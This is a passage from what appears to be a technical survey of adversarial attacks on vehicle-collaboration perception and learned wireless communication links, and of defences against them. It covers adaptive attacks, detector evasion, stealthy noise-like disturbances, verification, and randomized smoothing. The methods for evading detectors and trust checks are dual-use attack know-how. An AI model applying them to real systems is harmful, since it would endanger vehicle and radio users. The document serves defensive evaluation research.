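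*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes ROBOSAC, which tries random subsets of the other vehicles until it finds one whose combined result agrees with the ego vehicle's view. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) presents a similar method, PASAC, which does not need an advance estimate of how likely a vehicle is to be hostile. In *From Threat to Trust*, Wang, Muller and colleagues (2025) introduced LUCIA, which gives more weight to vehicles whose feature maps are close to the others'. *CP-Guard+* (2025) describes a detector that learns to separate the features of honest and hostile vehicles, without checking the final detections.

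He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, tested how well such checks work against several attackers. They used an attack called Pretend Benign, which hides objects that the ego vehicle sees poorly and invents others where the ego vehicle has little evidence, but leaves objects that all the vehicles see clearly almost untouched. It therefore exploits the places where shared perception is most useful. Their own defence, GLST, combines three comparisons: overall similarity between vehicles, local differences in important areas, and similarity to the ego vehicle's own features. The table shows average precision, a detection score from 0 to 1, which was 0.91 without an attack.

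| Defence | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| ROBOSAC | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| LUCIA | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| GLST | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

LUCIA does best against one attacker and provides almost no protection against two. A simple case shows how this can happen. Take two honest and two hostile vehicles, and let X be the distance between the feature maps of an honest and a hostile one. If the honest maps are a distance D apart and the hostile ones a distance d apart, the average distance to the other three vehicles is

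(D + 2X)/3 for an honest vehicle and (d + 2X)/3 for a hostile one.

The hostile vehicles look more trustworthy whenever d is smaller than D, however far they are from the honest ones. Honest vehicles see the scene from different places, so their maps differ. In the test with two attackers, LUCIA gave honest vehicles an average trust of 0.68 and hostile ones 0.62, while GLST gave honest vehicles 0.32 and hostile ones 0.02.

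The attackers in He and colleagues' study computed their disturbances separately but used the same objective, which may have been enough to make the disturbances similar. Attackers who deliberately coordinated their messages might do more damage. The study's attackers also optimised against the object detector, not GLST's trust scores. With more than three vehicles, GLST measures local differences from an average weighted by the overall similarity scores, so attackers who raised those scores could also distort the local comparison.

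There are two other reasons to be cautious about these results. ROBOSAC does much better against two attackers than against one, which He and colleagues do not explain. They also give no score for the ego vehicle on its own, so it is unclear how much of GLST's performance comes from sharing and how much from ignoring the other vehicles.

In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a defence that does not assume the ego vehicle is trustworthy. It compares the current detections with those from the previous frame. The similarity between successive frames was about 0.8 without an attack and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack. When the similarity drops, the method splits the vehicles into two groups and checks each group's result against the last accepted frame. Over several frames, it counts how often each vehicle belonged to a group that passed, and excludes those that never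 did.

With two of five vehicles hostile, a PGD attack reduced average precision from 0.81 to 0.17, and the defence restored it to 0.69. A vehicle on its own scored 0.56, so the defence preserved about half of the benefit of sharing. The method also identified every hostile vehicle when four of the five were hostile, where no majority vote could work.

This success depends on how the attackers behave. Yu and colleagues assume that the first frame is correct and that every hostile vehicle attacks in every attacked frame. Two colluding vehicles could take turns attacking. Each would then sometimes belong to a group that passes, and the method would no longer reliably exclude either. A disturbance that grows slowly, like the gradually shifted positions of the parked lorry, could also pass every check. *GCP* (2025) shows that a subtle attack can evade checks on single frames, and combines a comparison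 between vehicles with a reconstruction of earlier motion.

Vehicles can also work together to detect fabricated data. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, report that their method detected 91.5 per cent of attacks in simulation, with a false positive rate of 3 per cent. If one case in a hundred were an attack, the method would raise about three false alarms for every attack it detected.

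## Testing the defences against attackers who adapt

A designer has to settle on a defence before the attacker settles on an attack, so the attacker can study the defence and search for what it misses. Let L(d, a) be the damage that attack a does to a link with defence d. For any single attack a₀ that a researcher tests,

L(d, a₀) ≤ max over a of L(d, a).

The test therefore gives a lower bound on the worst damage an attacker can do, but the designer needs an upper bound. Only a proof can establish one, though a tester can get closer to the true maximum by searching hard for the worst attack on the specific defence being tested.

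Suppose a detector flags 99 per cent of the disturbances that a standard attack produces. Nobody designed that attack to avoid the detector, so the figure applies only to the disturbances that attack produces. If one harmful disturbance in a hundred goes undetected, an attacker who tests 100 of them on a copy of the detector has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that it misses. If that disturbance works for any message, the attacker can reuse it.

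### What happened to defences for image classifiers

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting adversarial images and defeated all of them by including each detector in the attacker's objective. They concluded that the properties researchers thought were typical of adversarial images were not intrinsic to them. An attacker who knew which property a detector measured could produce adversarial images without it.

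A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences and wholly or partly broke the seven that relied on masked gradients. The other two used adversarial training.

Designers then began to test their own defences against adaptive attacks, but often not thoroughly enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and circumvented all of them by tailoring the attack to each one. Slim and colleagues conclude from that work that many defences that add other mechanisms to adversarial training are less robust than adversarial training alone. An added mechanism may appear to help only because it interferes with the attack used in the test.

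Adversarial training has held up better than the alternatives, but it has improved slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached an accuracy of about 74 per cent on attacked CIFAR-10 images, up from the 46 per cent that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017 with the same limit on how much each pixel could change. They predicted that accuracy would level off at around 90 per cent even with larger models and more data, partly because the attacks change some images so much that people misread them too. Newer defences that repair images with diffusion models also seem to weaken when attackers adapt to them, as a small test in *Keep It Real* (2025) suggests.

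These figures are a useful check on claims about communication links if the attackers are comparable. SemMixed's average CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack is far higher than the 74 per cent, but the two are not directly comparable because SemMixed's attackers did not know the image and nobody retrained their generators against the finished link.

### Requirements for a communication link

The attacker's gradient has to pass through every part of the defence, including any filter, repair network or reordering step. If a step has no usable derivative, the tester can replace it with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient, but should measure the damage on the real system. Leaving a step out of the gradient calculation simulates an attacker who does not know about it, as the main test of SignDeepSC did with the scrambler.

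A radio attacker cannot know the noise in advance and may not know the current gain, so the tester should average the gradient over many simulated channels. If the gradient in each coordinate is normally distributed across channel draws, with a standard deviation ten times its mean, an attacker who uses one draw chooses the wrong sign for 46 per cent of the coordinates. Averaging over 100 draws reduces this to 16 per cent, and over 400 draws to 2 per cent. To first order, the rise in the loss is proportional to the share of correct signs minus the share of wrong ones, so one draw achieves only 8 per cent of the possible rise, 100 draws achieve 68 per cent, and 400 achieve 95 per cent. The tester should then measure the damage on new channel draws, because a disturbance may fit the old ones by chance.

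The search also needs enough steps and several starting points. From a random start, a coordinate may have to move from −ε to +ε, so the number of steps times the step size should be at least 2ε. The tester can then add steps until the damage stops increasing. If only one start in ten leads to a seriously damaging disturbance, a single search will usually miss it, but 20 searches will find one 88 per cent of the time.

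If the receiver has a validator, the attacker needs an output that is wrong and still passes. The objective becomes

maximise the harm done by ŝ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and V(ŝ, k) = 1.

The tester should report three rates: wrong messages accepted, wrong messages stopped, and correct messages refused. Accuracy alone does not distinguish a receiver that rejects a false command from one that carries it out.

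Transfer attacks provide an independent check on the white-box attack. The tester computes a disturbance on another model, such as the undefended link, and applies it to the defended one. If this does more damage than the white-box attack, the white-box search has failed to find the strongest disturbance. The tester should also record the worst result for each message across all attacks. If two attacks each cause errors in 20 per cent of messages, but never in the same ones, an attacker who can choose between them for each message causes errors in 40 per cent.

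Finally, the tester should raise the budget above the level used in training until the defence fails, because a designer needs to know whether performance declines gradually or collapses. Large budgets also help check that the attack works. If the signals for two messages are a distance of 1.41 apart, a disturbance of that length can turn one signal exactly into the other, and any decoder that normally works must then output the wrong message. If the attack still fails, the attack is faulty. A larger budget should also never help the defender, because it includes all the smaller disturbances. The slight rise in SignDeepSC's FGSM score during Alhaj and colleagues' joint attack is therefore another sign that FGSM was too weak for the test.

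### How the main studies measure up

The table covers nine defences that their designers reported as at least partly successful. "Unmet" means the tests did not meet the requirement, and "unreported" means it is unclear from the description of the study whether they did. A dash means the requirement does not apply.

| Study | Gradients through the whole defence | Averaging over the channel | Enough steps and restarts | Validator in the objective | Transfer attack | Budget above training |
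|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slim and colleagues, layer-wise training | Met | Unmet | Unmet | – | Unmet | Met at the embeddings only |
| Alhaj and colleagues, SignDeepSC | Unmet in the main test | Unreported | Unmet | – | Unreported | Met |
| Dong and colleagues, adversarial network | Unmet | Met | Unreported | – | Met | Unreported |
| Nan and colleagues, SemMixed | Unmet | Met | Unreported | – | Unreported | Unreported |
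| Melacci and colleagues, logical rules | Met | – | Unreported | Met | Met | Met |
| Gürel and colleagues, rules and detectors | Unmet | – | Unreported | Unmet | Met | Unreported |
| Tahenni and colleagues, cross-layer defence | Unreported | Unreported | Unreported | Unmet | Unreported | Unreported |
| Xue and colleagues, message filter | Met | – | Unreported | Met | Unreported | Unreported |
| He and colleagues, GLST | Unmet | – | Unreported | Unmet | Unreported | Unreported |

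None of the nine clearly meets every requirement that applies to it. In particular, no radio-link defence in the table has clearly been tested against an attacker who both knew its final weights and accounted for the channel's randomness.

Tahenni and colleagues' attacker knew the detector's threshold, but the validator requirement is still unmet because the search mostly failed to respect it.

Attackers who optimised against Melacci's rules and Xue's filter removed much of the benefit of both. Xue and colleagues' attacker learned by trial and error instead of following gradients, which serves the same purpose. Until someone tests the other validators and filters this way, their published results are best read as upper limits on the protection they offer.

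### Disturbances that resemble ordinary noise

Detectors that look for unusual signals give attackers a reason to make their disturbances look ordinary. In *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack on Intelligent End-to-End Autoencoder-based Communication System*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to make the decoder assign a low probability to the true message, and to make the attacked signal hard for a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish from a clean one. A weight λ between 0 and 1 balances these aims, so a stealthier attack may do less damage. In simulations that included fading and a high-speed railway channel, they report higher block error rates than earlier attacks achieved. Their training uses the decoder's output, so an attacker would need either that decoder or a good substitute, although they present the attack as needing no information about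 the target.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues extended the idea in *Intelligent Disruption* (July 2026) to several attackers, each aiming a directional signal at a different receiver. Some of each signal leaks to the other receivers, and the combined leakage could reveal the attack, so one network sets the attackers' transmit powers from the receivers' positions. Another generates disturbances suited to the current path from attacker to receiver, and learns to make the attacked signals resemble clean ones. Jiang and colleagues report that in simulation the attack was harder to detect than earlier ones, did more damage and adapted better to changing channels. To study the worst case, they assume that the attackers are well informed and synchronised with the link.

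Their rule for choosing power does less for stealth than it may appear to. For each receiver, they take the ratio

P·e / (leakage + σ²),

where P is the power of the attacker aiming at that receiver, e is the gain of the path and σ² is the noise power. They maximise the product of these ratios. If all the attackers double their power, the leakage doubles but the noise stays the same, so every ratio increases. The best solution therefore always has at least one attacker at maximum power. The rule balances the attackers against each other, but only the chosen maximum keeps the total power low.

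A disturbance that is independent of the message and distributed exactly like Gaussian noise causes only as many errors as slightly stronger noise would. A more harmful attack must therefore differ from noise in some way, even if a given detector misses it. The receiver can also look for the errors an attack causes. Suppose the sender includes 20 known test messages at times the attacker cannot predict, and an attack raises the error rate from 1 to 50 per cent. The receiver would then see about ten errors instead of the usual zero or one. A poor channel could also cause this many errors, so the receiver would have to check whether the measured noise explains them. An attack on one class of image, such as SemAdv, would escape this test unless the test messages included that class.

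### Magmaw, an attack with real radios

*Magmaw* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested a perturbation generator over the air instead of only in simulation. The sender, receiver and attacker were software-defined radios, whose signal processing runs largely in software. They operated indoors at 2.4 GHz, with and without a direct line of sight. The attacker targeted four learned links, which carried images, video, speech and text. At the receiver, the perturbation had 1 to 10 per cent of the signal's power (−20 to −10 dB).

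The attacker in this study knows much less than a white-box attacker. It has no access to the target's networks or their output, is not synchronised with the link, and does not know which kind of data the sender is transmitting, how the sender modulates it or which subcarrier carries which number. To compensate, Chang and colleagues trained the generator on substitute links for all four kinds of data and varied the unknown settings at random.

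The attack lowered the peak signal-to-noise ratio of received images by up to 8.04 dB and cut the BLEU score for text to as low as 0.338. When the receiver passed its output to a video or audio-visual classifier, the attack succeeded 81.6 per cent of the time on average, 8.7 per cent less than a white-box attack. Bahramali's earlier generator, trained on the small autoencoder's messages, did about as much damage to these links as random noise, so even a defence that did nothing would have looked robust if tested only against that generator.

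Chang and colleagues then gave defenders different amounts of information. Unless otherwise stated in the table, the defender knew the generator's architecture, the training method and the channel statistics, but not the generator's weights.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training with the defender's own generator | Did not protect the link, and lowered quality without an attack |
| Subtracting a disturbance from the defender's own generator | Made the received data worse |
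| Detector trained on the defender's disturbances and updated in use | Little better than guessing |
| Subtraction by a defender who knows every detail, including timing | Removed the attack |
| The same, but without the time and frequency offsets | Weakened the attack by at most 21 per cent |

Adversarial training failed even though the attacker did not optimise against the retrained link. An attacker who did so should do at least as well. Chang and colleagues attribute the failure to the huge number of possible disturbances and the differences between the two generators. Their result applies to one training procedure, though, and a procedure that searches for new disturbances against the current weights at every step might work better.

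The detector's failure on the radio channel repeats Carlini and Wagner's result. Chang and colleagues trained the generator with a discriminator. The updated detector found about 75 per cent of the attacks when the discriminator was left out of training, but at most 12 per cent of those on text when it was included. A better measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the detector gives an attacked signal a higher score than a clean one. After the update, this was between 0.544 and 0.571, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

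Even a detector this weak could reveal an attack that lasts long enough. If the scores for clean and attacked signals are normally distributed with equal spread, an area of 0.571 means that the attack raises the average score by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Over 400 independent signals, the average score would shift by five standard errors, or about three at the lower area of 0.544. A gradual change in the channel might cause a similar shift, so the receiver would need recent clean signals for comparison.

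Chang and colleagues also attacked a network that locates a device from its radio signals. They first adversarially trained it against RAFA, an attack that Liu, Xu and colleagues designed in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems* to work over a real channel without synchronisation. With no attack, 99 per cent of the location errors were below 1.03 metres, but under Magmaw this limit rose to 9.8 metres. Magmaw did 1.73 times as much damage as RAFA on average, so training against one realistic attack did not protect the network well against another.

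Encryption did not stop Magmaw either. Chang and colleagues encrypted the images with a scheme that works directly on the transmitted numbers, and the attack still lowered image quality by up to 5.88 dB. In this scheme, a disturbance added to the encrypted numbers remains after decryption.

### What a radio attacker has to achieve

A radio attacker has to get the timing, the path and the power right. In a 20 MHz channel with 64 subcarriers, a one-sample delay is 50 nanoseconds, the time a radio signal takes to travel 15 metres. This delay rotates the phase of the disturbance on subcarrier k by k/64 of a full circle. A disturbance with equal power on 52 subcarriers centred on the carrier frequency then keeps only 18 per cent of its intended first-order effect. Frequency errors also matter, because at 2.4 GHz a clock error of one part in a million rotates the phase through a full circle every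 0.4 milliseconds.

Attackers can train a generator to tolerate such offsets, as Chang and colleagues did, but the disturbance must then work across many alignments, so it cannot be ideal for each one. Timing also limits the defender, since even the best-informed defender in the Magmaw experiments could remove the attack only when it knew the offsets.

The attacker also has to allow for how the path to the receiver changes the disturbance. The attacker can estimate this path from the receiver's own signals, since a radio path is the same in both directions on the same frequency. Chang and colleagues assumed only that the attacker knew the path's statistics, which they obtained from 2,000 measurements with the antenna in different positions. A real attacker may not be able to collect such measurements near the target and would then have to rely on a general model. Many simulations avoid this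 difficulty. For example, Ho and colleagues and Chen and colleagues add the disturbance directly to the received signal.

According to *DeepGuard*, a key obstacle to real attacks is that the attacker must choose a power without knowing how strong the legitimate signal is at the receiver. Without obstacles or reflections, received power falls by 6 dB each time the distance doubles. An attacker who misjudges the distance from the sender to the receiver by a factor of two therefore misses the intended power ratio by 6 dB, more than half the range of ratios in the Magmaw tests. An attack with too little power does little damage, and one with too much is easy to detect.

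*DeepGuard* also counts Magmaw among studies limited mainly to simulation, although Magmaw includes radio experiments. But those experiments do not show that an attacker can solve the power problem unaided, because Chang and colleagues set the strength of the disturbance relative to the measured strength of the received signal.

These obstacles make a successful radio attack less likely, but they are not part of the defence. An attacker can overcome some of them with better equipment or a position closer to the receiver, and none of them protects against changes to the source or inside the sender. A tester should therefore measure the damage twice, first for an attacker with perfect timing, path knowledge and power control, then for one with realistic errors in all three. If a defence works only in the second test, its protection depends on the attacker's equipment.

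## Proving robustness within a fixed perturbation budget

A proof can supply the upper bound on an attacker's success that testing cannot. Let z be the latent representation of a message, Δ a set of disturbances and F everything that turns the received vector into an answer. The claim to prove is

F(z + δ) = F(z) for every δ in Δ.

If the claim of robustness is true, no attacker who stays within the perturbation budget Δ can change the answer, no matter what they know or how long they search. The proofs in this section assume a limit on the size of the disturbance, whereas the guarantee that Sun and colleagues gave for messages between agents assumes a limit on the number of hostile messages.

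### How a verifier works

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that no disturbance within the budget changes the network's classification, or to find one that does. The simplest method passes intervals through the network. If a neuron computes 2a − b and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, its output lies between −1 and 2, and the next layer starts from that interval. If the lowest possible score of the expected class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the proof succeeds.

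Interval arithmetic gives bounds that contain every possible value but can be too wide, because it does not track how numbers depend on each other. For example, if two neurons output the same number u, between −1 and 1, and a later neuron subtracts one output from the other, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. If the verifier splits the range of u at 0 and treats the halves separately, each half gives a range from −1 to 1. Better verifiers use sloping lines as bounds, which keep some of the dependence, and split only where the bounds are too loose.

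Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A verifier can calculate exactly once the sign of each neuron's input is known. But if the signs for 30 neurons are unknown, there can be 2³⁰ cases, about a billion, so a verifier may run out of time even on a small network.

### VSCAN

In February 2026, *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* introduced VSCAN, which applies such verifiers to a complete learned link. The attacker uses a perturbation generator like that of Bahramali and colleagues. VSCAN works in three steps:

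1. It finds the smallest and largest value that each coordinate of the generator's output can take. It does this by mixed integer programming, which optimises over whole numbers and continuous variables together. A variable that can only be 0 or 1 records whether each ReLU neuron is off or on, and a further constraint limits the power of each coordinate.
2. It joins the encoder, the channel, the decoder and an image classifier into one network. The inputs that can vary are the blur of the source image, the attacker's disturbance and the channel noise.
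3. It searches for a combination that makes the classifier's answer differ from its answer for the original image. A standard attack goes first, and the verifier takes over if the attack fails.

VSCAN may find a counterexample, which shows that the link is vulnerable, or prove that none exists. If it runs out of time first, the result is inconclusive.

The limits from the first step form a box that contains every disturbance the generator can produce, and usually many others. For example, if two coordinates of the generator's output are always equal, the box still allows them to differ. A proof of robustness for the box also covers any other attack that fits inside it. The generator may be unable to produce a counterexample found in the box, so VSCAN checks whether some input to the generator causes the error.

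VSCAN was tested on ten images, one per class, from each of two datasets: FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10. The networks had about 160,000 parameters in total. Each image was tested with ten ranges of the generator's random input and three power limits, from −10 to −5 dB relative to the signal, giving 300 properties to prove per dataset.

VSCAN proved 263 of the 600 properties and found counterexamples to 291. If both figures come from the same verifier, 46 properties remain unresolved. CIFAR-10 accounts for 232 of the counterexamples, so at most 68 of its 300 properties can be true. At least 195 of the proofs must therefore concern images of clothing.

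PGD, which used full information about the link and the image, also found 291 failures. On FashionMNIST, the generator found 13 failures on average, compared with 59 for PGD, so testing with the generator alone would have missed more than three quarters of the failures that PGD found.

### Whether small latent representations are safer

Another experiment covered 900 properties, with power limits from −5 to 5 dB and latent representations of 16, 32 or 64 numbers. The table shows the results for NeuralSAT, the more successful of the two verifiers, and for PGD.

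| Latent dimension | Failures found by PGD | Counterexamples found by NeuralSAT | Properties proved | Time run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 106 | 105 | 150 | 45 |
| 32 | 95 | 95 | 13 | 192 |
| 64 | 91 | 94 | 1 | 205 |

VSCAN's designers conclude that small latent representations are more secure, but the table shows only that they are easier to verify. The number of proofs fell for larger representations because the verifier ran out of time more often, and PGD found more failures at 16 dimensions than at 64.

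The other verifier, αβ-CROWN, found 107 counterexamples at 16 dimensions. Between 107 and 150 properties are therefore vulnerable at that size, since NeuralSAT proved the other 150 robust. At 64 dimensions the number could be anywhere from 94 to 299, so the larger representation could be safer or much less safe.

The number of properties proved also depends on the tool. At 16 dimensions, αβ-CROWN proved only 98 properties, although at least 150 are true. Designers who need a proof still have a good reason to choose a small latent representation, because a proof is unlikely for a large one.

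Power has a clearer effect. As the power limit rose from −5 to 5 dB, NeuralSAT's counterexamples increased from 66 to 125 and its proofs fell from 81 to 35.

### What the VSCAN proofs leave out

Each proof applies to only one image, so a proof for one picture of a shoe gives no guarantee for another. Ten images are too few to estimate how often a proof would succeed in practice.

The proofs also directly cover only a small fraction of the generator's possible inputs. The generator's random input has one number for each latent coordinate, and an attacker draws each number separately between −1 and 1. Each property in VSCAN requires all of these numbers to lie in the same narrow range, such as −1 to −0.8. With 16 numbers and ten such ranges, the chance that a random input meets this requirement is 10 × 0.1¹⁶, or one in 10¹⁵. Other inputs may still produce disturbances inside the boxes, but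 the proofs do not show this. A generator with different weights, or an attacker with more power, could also produce disturbances outside the boxes.

Ordinary channel noise can also exceed VSCAN's limits, which allow for up to three standard deviations in each coordinate. At least one coordinate exceeds this in about 4 per cent of transmissions with 16 coordinates and 16 per cent of those with 64. The model also leaves out fading and includes no change to the source other than blur.

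VSCAN can prove that a wrong label is robust, because it compares the classifier's label under attack with its label for the clean image, not with the true label. The classifiers are right on 88 per cent of FashionMNIST images and 80 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. For the rest, a proof guarantees only that the wrong label will not change. A proof also does not guarantee the quality of the decoded image. Some decoded images in the proved cases are heavily distorted, although the classifier still labels them correctly.

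According to VSCAN's designers, verifiers in an annual competition have handled networks with 120 million parameters. Yet both verifiers failed on almost every robust candidate at 64 dimensions with much smaller networks, so network size is not the only obstacle.

### Bounds on the error in a decoded image

Where people or other systems use the decoded image, a designer needs a limit on its error. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) calculates such limits for the decoder of an image link. It bounds the mean absolute error, which is the average difference between sent and decoded pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. The method does not split the problem into cases, so it can only return "safe" or "unknown".

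When Le and colleagues trained their largest decoder in the ordinary way, the certified bound on its error was above 1 at every SNR, which is useless because the error can never exceed 1. They then retrained the decoder with a penalty on its Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change relative to a change in its input. They calculate an upper limit on this constant by finding the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input, then multiplying these factors together. Retraining reduced this upper limit from 215.6 to 25.5, and the certified bound on the error fell to 0.08.

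The smaller constant would not be enough by itself. At 30 dB, the highest SNR in the study, noise of three standard deviations in each of the 512 received numbers has a length of about 1.5. A decoder with a constant of 25.5 could turn that into a root-mean-square change of

25.5 × 1.5 / √3,072 ≈ 0.7

across the 3,072 pixel values. The much tighter bound of 0.08 comes from following the numbers through each layer, which works better when the layers stretch them less.

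Knowing the constant also lets us calculate the lower bound on attack power that Zhang and colleagues derived for learned image links. If the clean MSE is 0.0025 and the attacker wants to raise it to 0.03, a constant of 25.5 guarantees only that the attack needs at least about 0.0003 of the signal's power. Their gradient attack on a different link needed 0.11. Some of the gap reflects differences between the links, but a bound that assumes the steepest possible slope in every layer will usually be far below the power an attack needs.

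Under fading, a small phase error remains after the receiver corrects for the channel, and it rotates every received symbol by the same angle. If the verifier gives each symbol its own interval, it also covers cases in which one symbol rotates by +10° and the next by −10°, which this kind of fading cannot produce. Le and colleagues instead represented the shared rotation by two numbers. For the largest decoder, this lowered the median certified error from 0.46 to 0.27. With phase errors of up to 10°, they certified 192 cases as safe, compared with 19 using separate intervals.

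They also sent images between two real radios. The worst error across ten images, one from each CIFAR-10 class, was 0.082, below the certified limit of 0.128. There was no attacker, so this tests whether the model describes an ordinary radio link, but not the proof's treatment of deliberate disturbances.

The proof covers an attack as long as the noise and the attack together stay within the limit for each coordinate. But a radio attacker can put all their power into one coordinate. The attack needs an energy of just over 9σ² to exceed the limit of three standard deviations there, while the noise in all 512 coordinates has an average energy of 512σ². An attacker with less than 2 per cent of the noise power can therefore push the signal outside the certified region, though this does not necessarily cause any damage. In their survey of defences, Zhang and colleagues recommend stating certified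 regions in terms that describe real radio links, such as SNR ranges.

### A certificate for speech that relies on measurements

Tahenni and colleagues claim to guarantee a minimum speech quality for the autoencoder in their cross-layer defence. They give it a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.2, so a disturbance of length 0.05 can change its output by at most 0.06. They multiply 0.06 by 1.7, the slope of a line fitted to speech quality (PESQ) scores, and conclude that PESQ cannot fall below 3.2 − 0.102 = 3.098.

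Only the first part could be a proof. The slope of 1.7 describes an average relationship in 2,620 recordings, so a particular disturbance could lower the quality more than average.

The constant is also doubtful. Tahenni and colleagues use spectral normalisation, which is supposed to stop each layer from enlarging any change to its input. If it did, and the functions between layers did not enlarge changes either, the network's constant would be at most 1. But they measured 1.18 on 10,000 samples and rounded it up to 1.2. Measuring samples can only show that the constant is at least 1.18.

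*Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge with Properly Trained Denoisers* (2019) suggests an explanation. Ordinary spectral normalisation underestimates how much a convolutional layer can stretch its input. In a network of four such layers, the true stretch factors were 3.01, 2.96, 2.82 and 1.31, so the guaranteed limit for the whole network was about 33 instead of 1. Tahenni and colleagues' autoencoder is also convolutional.

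Tahenni and colleagues' certificate does not cover their own main attack. It covers disturbances with a total length of up to 0.05, while the attack may change every coordinate by 0.05. For a vector of 512 numbers, that allows a length of 1.13, about 23 times the certified limit. They acknowledge this gap and exclude fully adaptive attackers from the guarantee.

### Randomized smoothing

Verifiers have to follow every layer of a network. Randomized smoothing, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) developed for classifiers, treats the network as a black box. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, and takes the most common answer. A small disturbance shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot change a clear majority. *Position* (2025) gives the certified radius, the length of disturbance that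 the vote is sure to withstand, as

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, p₁ is a lower limit on the probability of the most common answer, and p₂ is an upper limit on the probability of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The guarantee is statistical, because the defender must estimate these probabilities from a sample. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network classifies every copy the same way. With 100 copies, the defender can be 99.9 per cent confident that p₁ is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.38. With 10,000 copies, the radius is 0.80. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) point out in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that certification therefore usually takes tens of thousands of passes through the network. A perturbation of length 0.80, spread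 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only 0.014.

Wireless researchers first applied smoothing to networks that classify signals rather than decode messages. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) used it to defend against perturbations sent over the air, and *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024) adapted it to modulation recognition.

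*Toward Polymorphic Backdoor against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning* (2026) applies smoothing to learned image links, as a defence against hidden triggers in the source image. The sender adds noise with σ = 0.25 to the image before encoding it, and the defended output is the average over many noisy versions. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, a change of length d in the source can move any pixel of this average by at most

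d · √(2/(πσ²)) = 3.2d.

For d = 0.1, the limit is 0.32, which still allows a visible change. The guarantee covers changes to the source but not to the radio signal. Because the noise enters before the encoder, the link must carry several noisy versions of each image before the receiver can average them.

Channel noise itself provides a similar guarantee against radio attacks. If the noise is Gaussian and the attacker chooses the disturbance p without knowing it, the theorem behind smoothing applies to any decoder. For a message with error rate e without an attack, the error rate under attack is at most

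Φ( Φ⁻¹(e) + ‖p‖/σ ),

where σ is now the standard deviation of the channel noise in each coordinate. If e is one in 10,000, a disturbance of length 2σ can raise the error rate to at most 4.3 per cent, but one of length 4σ could raise it to 61 per cent. This is a small budget for a long transmission. A length of 2σ corresponds to 57 per cent of the noise power over seven channel uses, but only 0.5 per cent over the 768 uses of the image link that Zhang and colleagues attacked.

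## What the defences cost

Adversarial training takes computing time mostly before the link enters service, while validation and repair take it mostly on each message. Which takes less overall therefore depends on the traffic. Seven extra hours of training come to 25 milliseconds of computing per message if the link carries a million messages before the next retraining, and to 25 microseconds if it carries a billion.

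### Passes through the network in training

Ordinary training runs each batch forwards through the link to compute the loss, then backwards to compute the gradients. If the two together count as one pass, mixed adversarial training needs one pass for the clean loss, one for the adversarial loss and one for each of the T attack steps, or T + 2 in all. That makes 3 passes for FGSM, 7 for five-step PGD and 12 for ten-step PGD. Slim and colleagues trained DeepSC for 80 epochs, so with five-step PGD they used as much computation as up to 560 ordinary epochs.

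The true figure is lower when the attack starts at an inner layer. The layers before that point give the same output whatever the disturbance, so they need to run forwards only once per batch. The search gradients also stop at the point of attack, and the gradients of the two losses can travel back through the earlier layers together. If a share u of the computing takes place after the point of attack, the cost is

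1 + (T + 1)u

passes. With u = 0.5, five-step PGD costs 4 passes instead of 7.

Even an attack on the source takes less computation than the simple count of T + 2 passes. The backward half of a pass takes roughly twice as long as the forward half because it computes one set of gradients for the weights and another to pass back through the layers. A search step needs only the second set, so it takes about two thirds as long as a full pass. Five-step PGD therefore takes the equivalent of about 5.3 passes, and ten-step PGD about 8.7. The joint defence of Slim and colleagues takes more because it runs two separate searches for every batch, which is at least 12 passes by the simple count.

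### Cheaper adversarial training

One backward pass can supply the gradients for both the weights and the disturbance, so a designer can run each batch several times in a row and update both after every pass. If each batch runs eight times and the number of rounds through the data falls from 80 to 10, the total computation is the same as for ordinary training. But each disturbance is one update out of date, and too many repeats can make the network fit the current batch at the expense of earlier ones.

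Another shortcut is to take a single FGSM step from a random point within the budget. With a clean loss in the mixture, this takes 3 passes. Starting from zero takes only 2, because the clean pass already provides the gradient. But image classifiers trained with one-step attacks sometimes suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD can drop almost to zero within a few rounds while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. The network has become robust to that particular step, but larger or smaller disturbances of the same kind still cause errors. A designer who tests only with FGSM will miss this failure, but a short PGD test after each round would reveal it in time to return to earlier weights.

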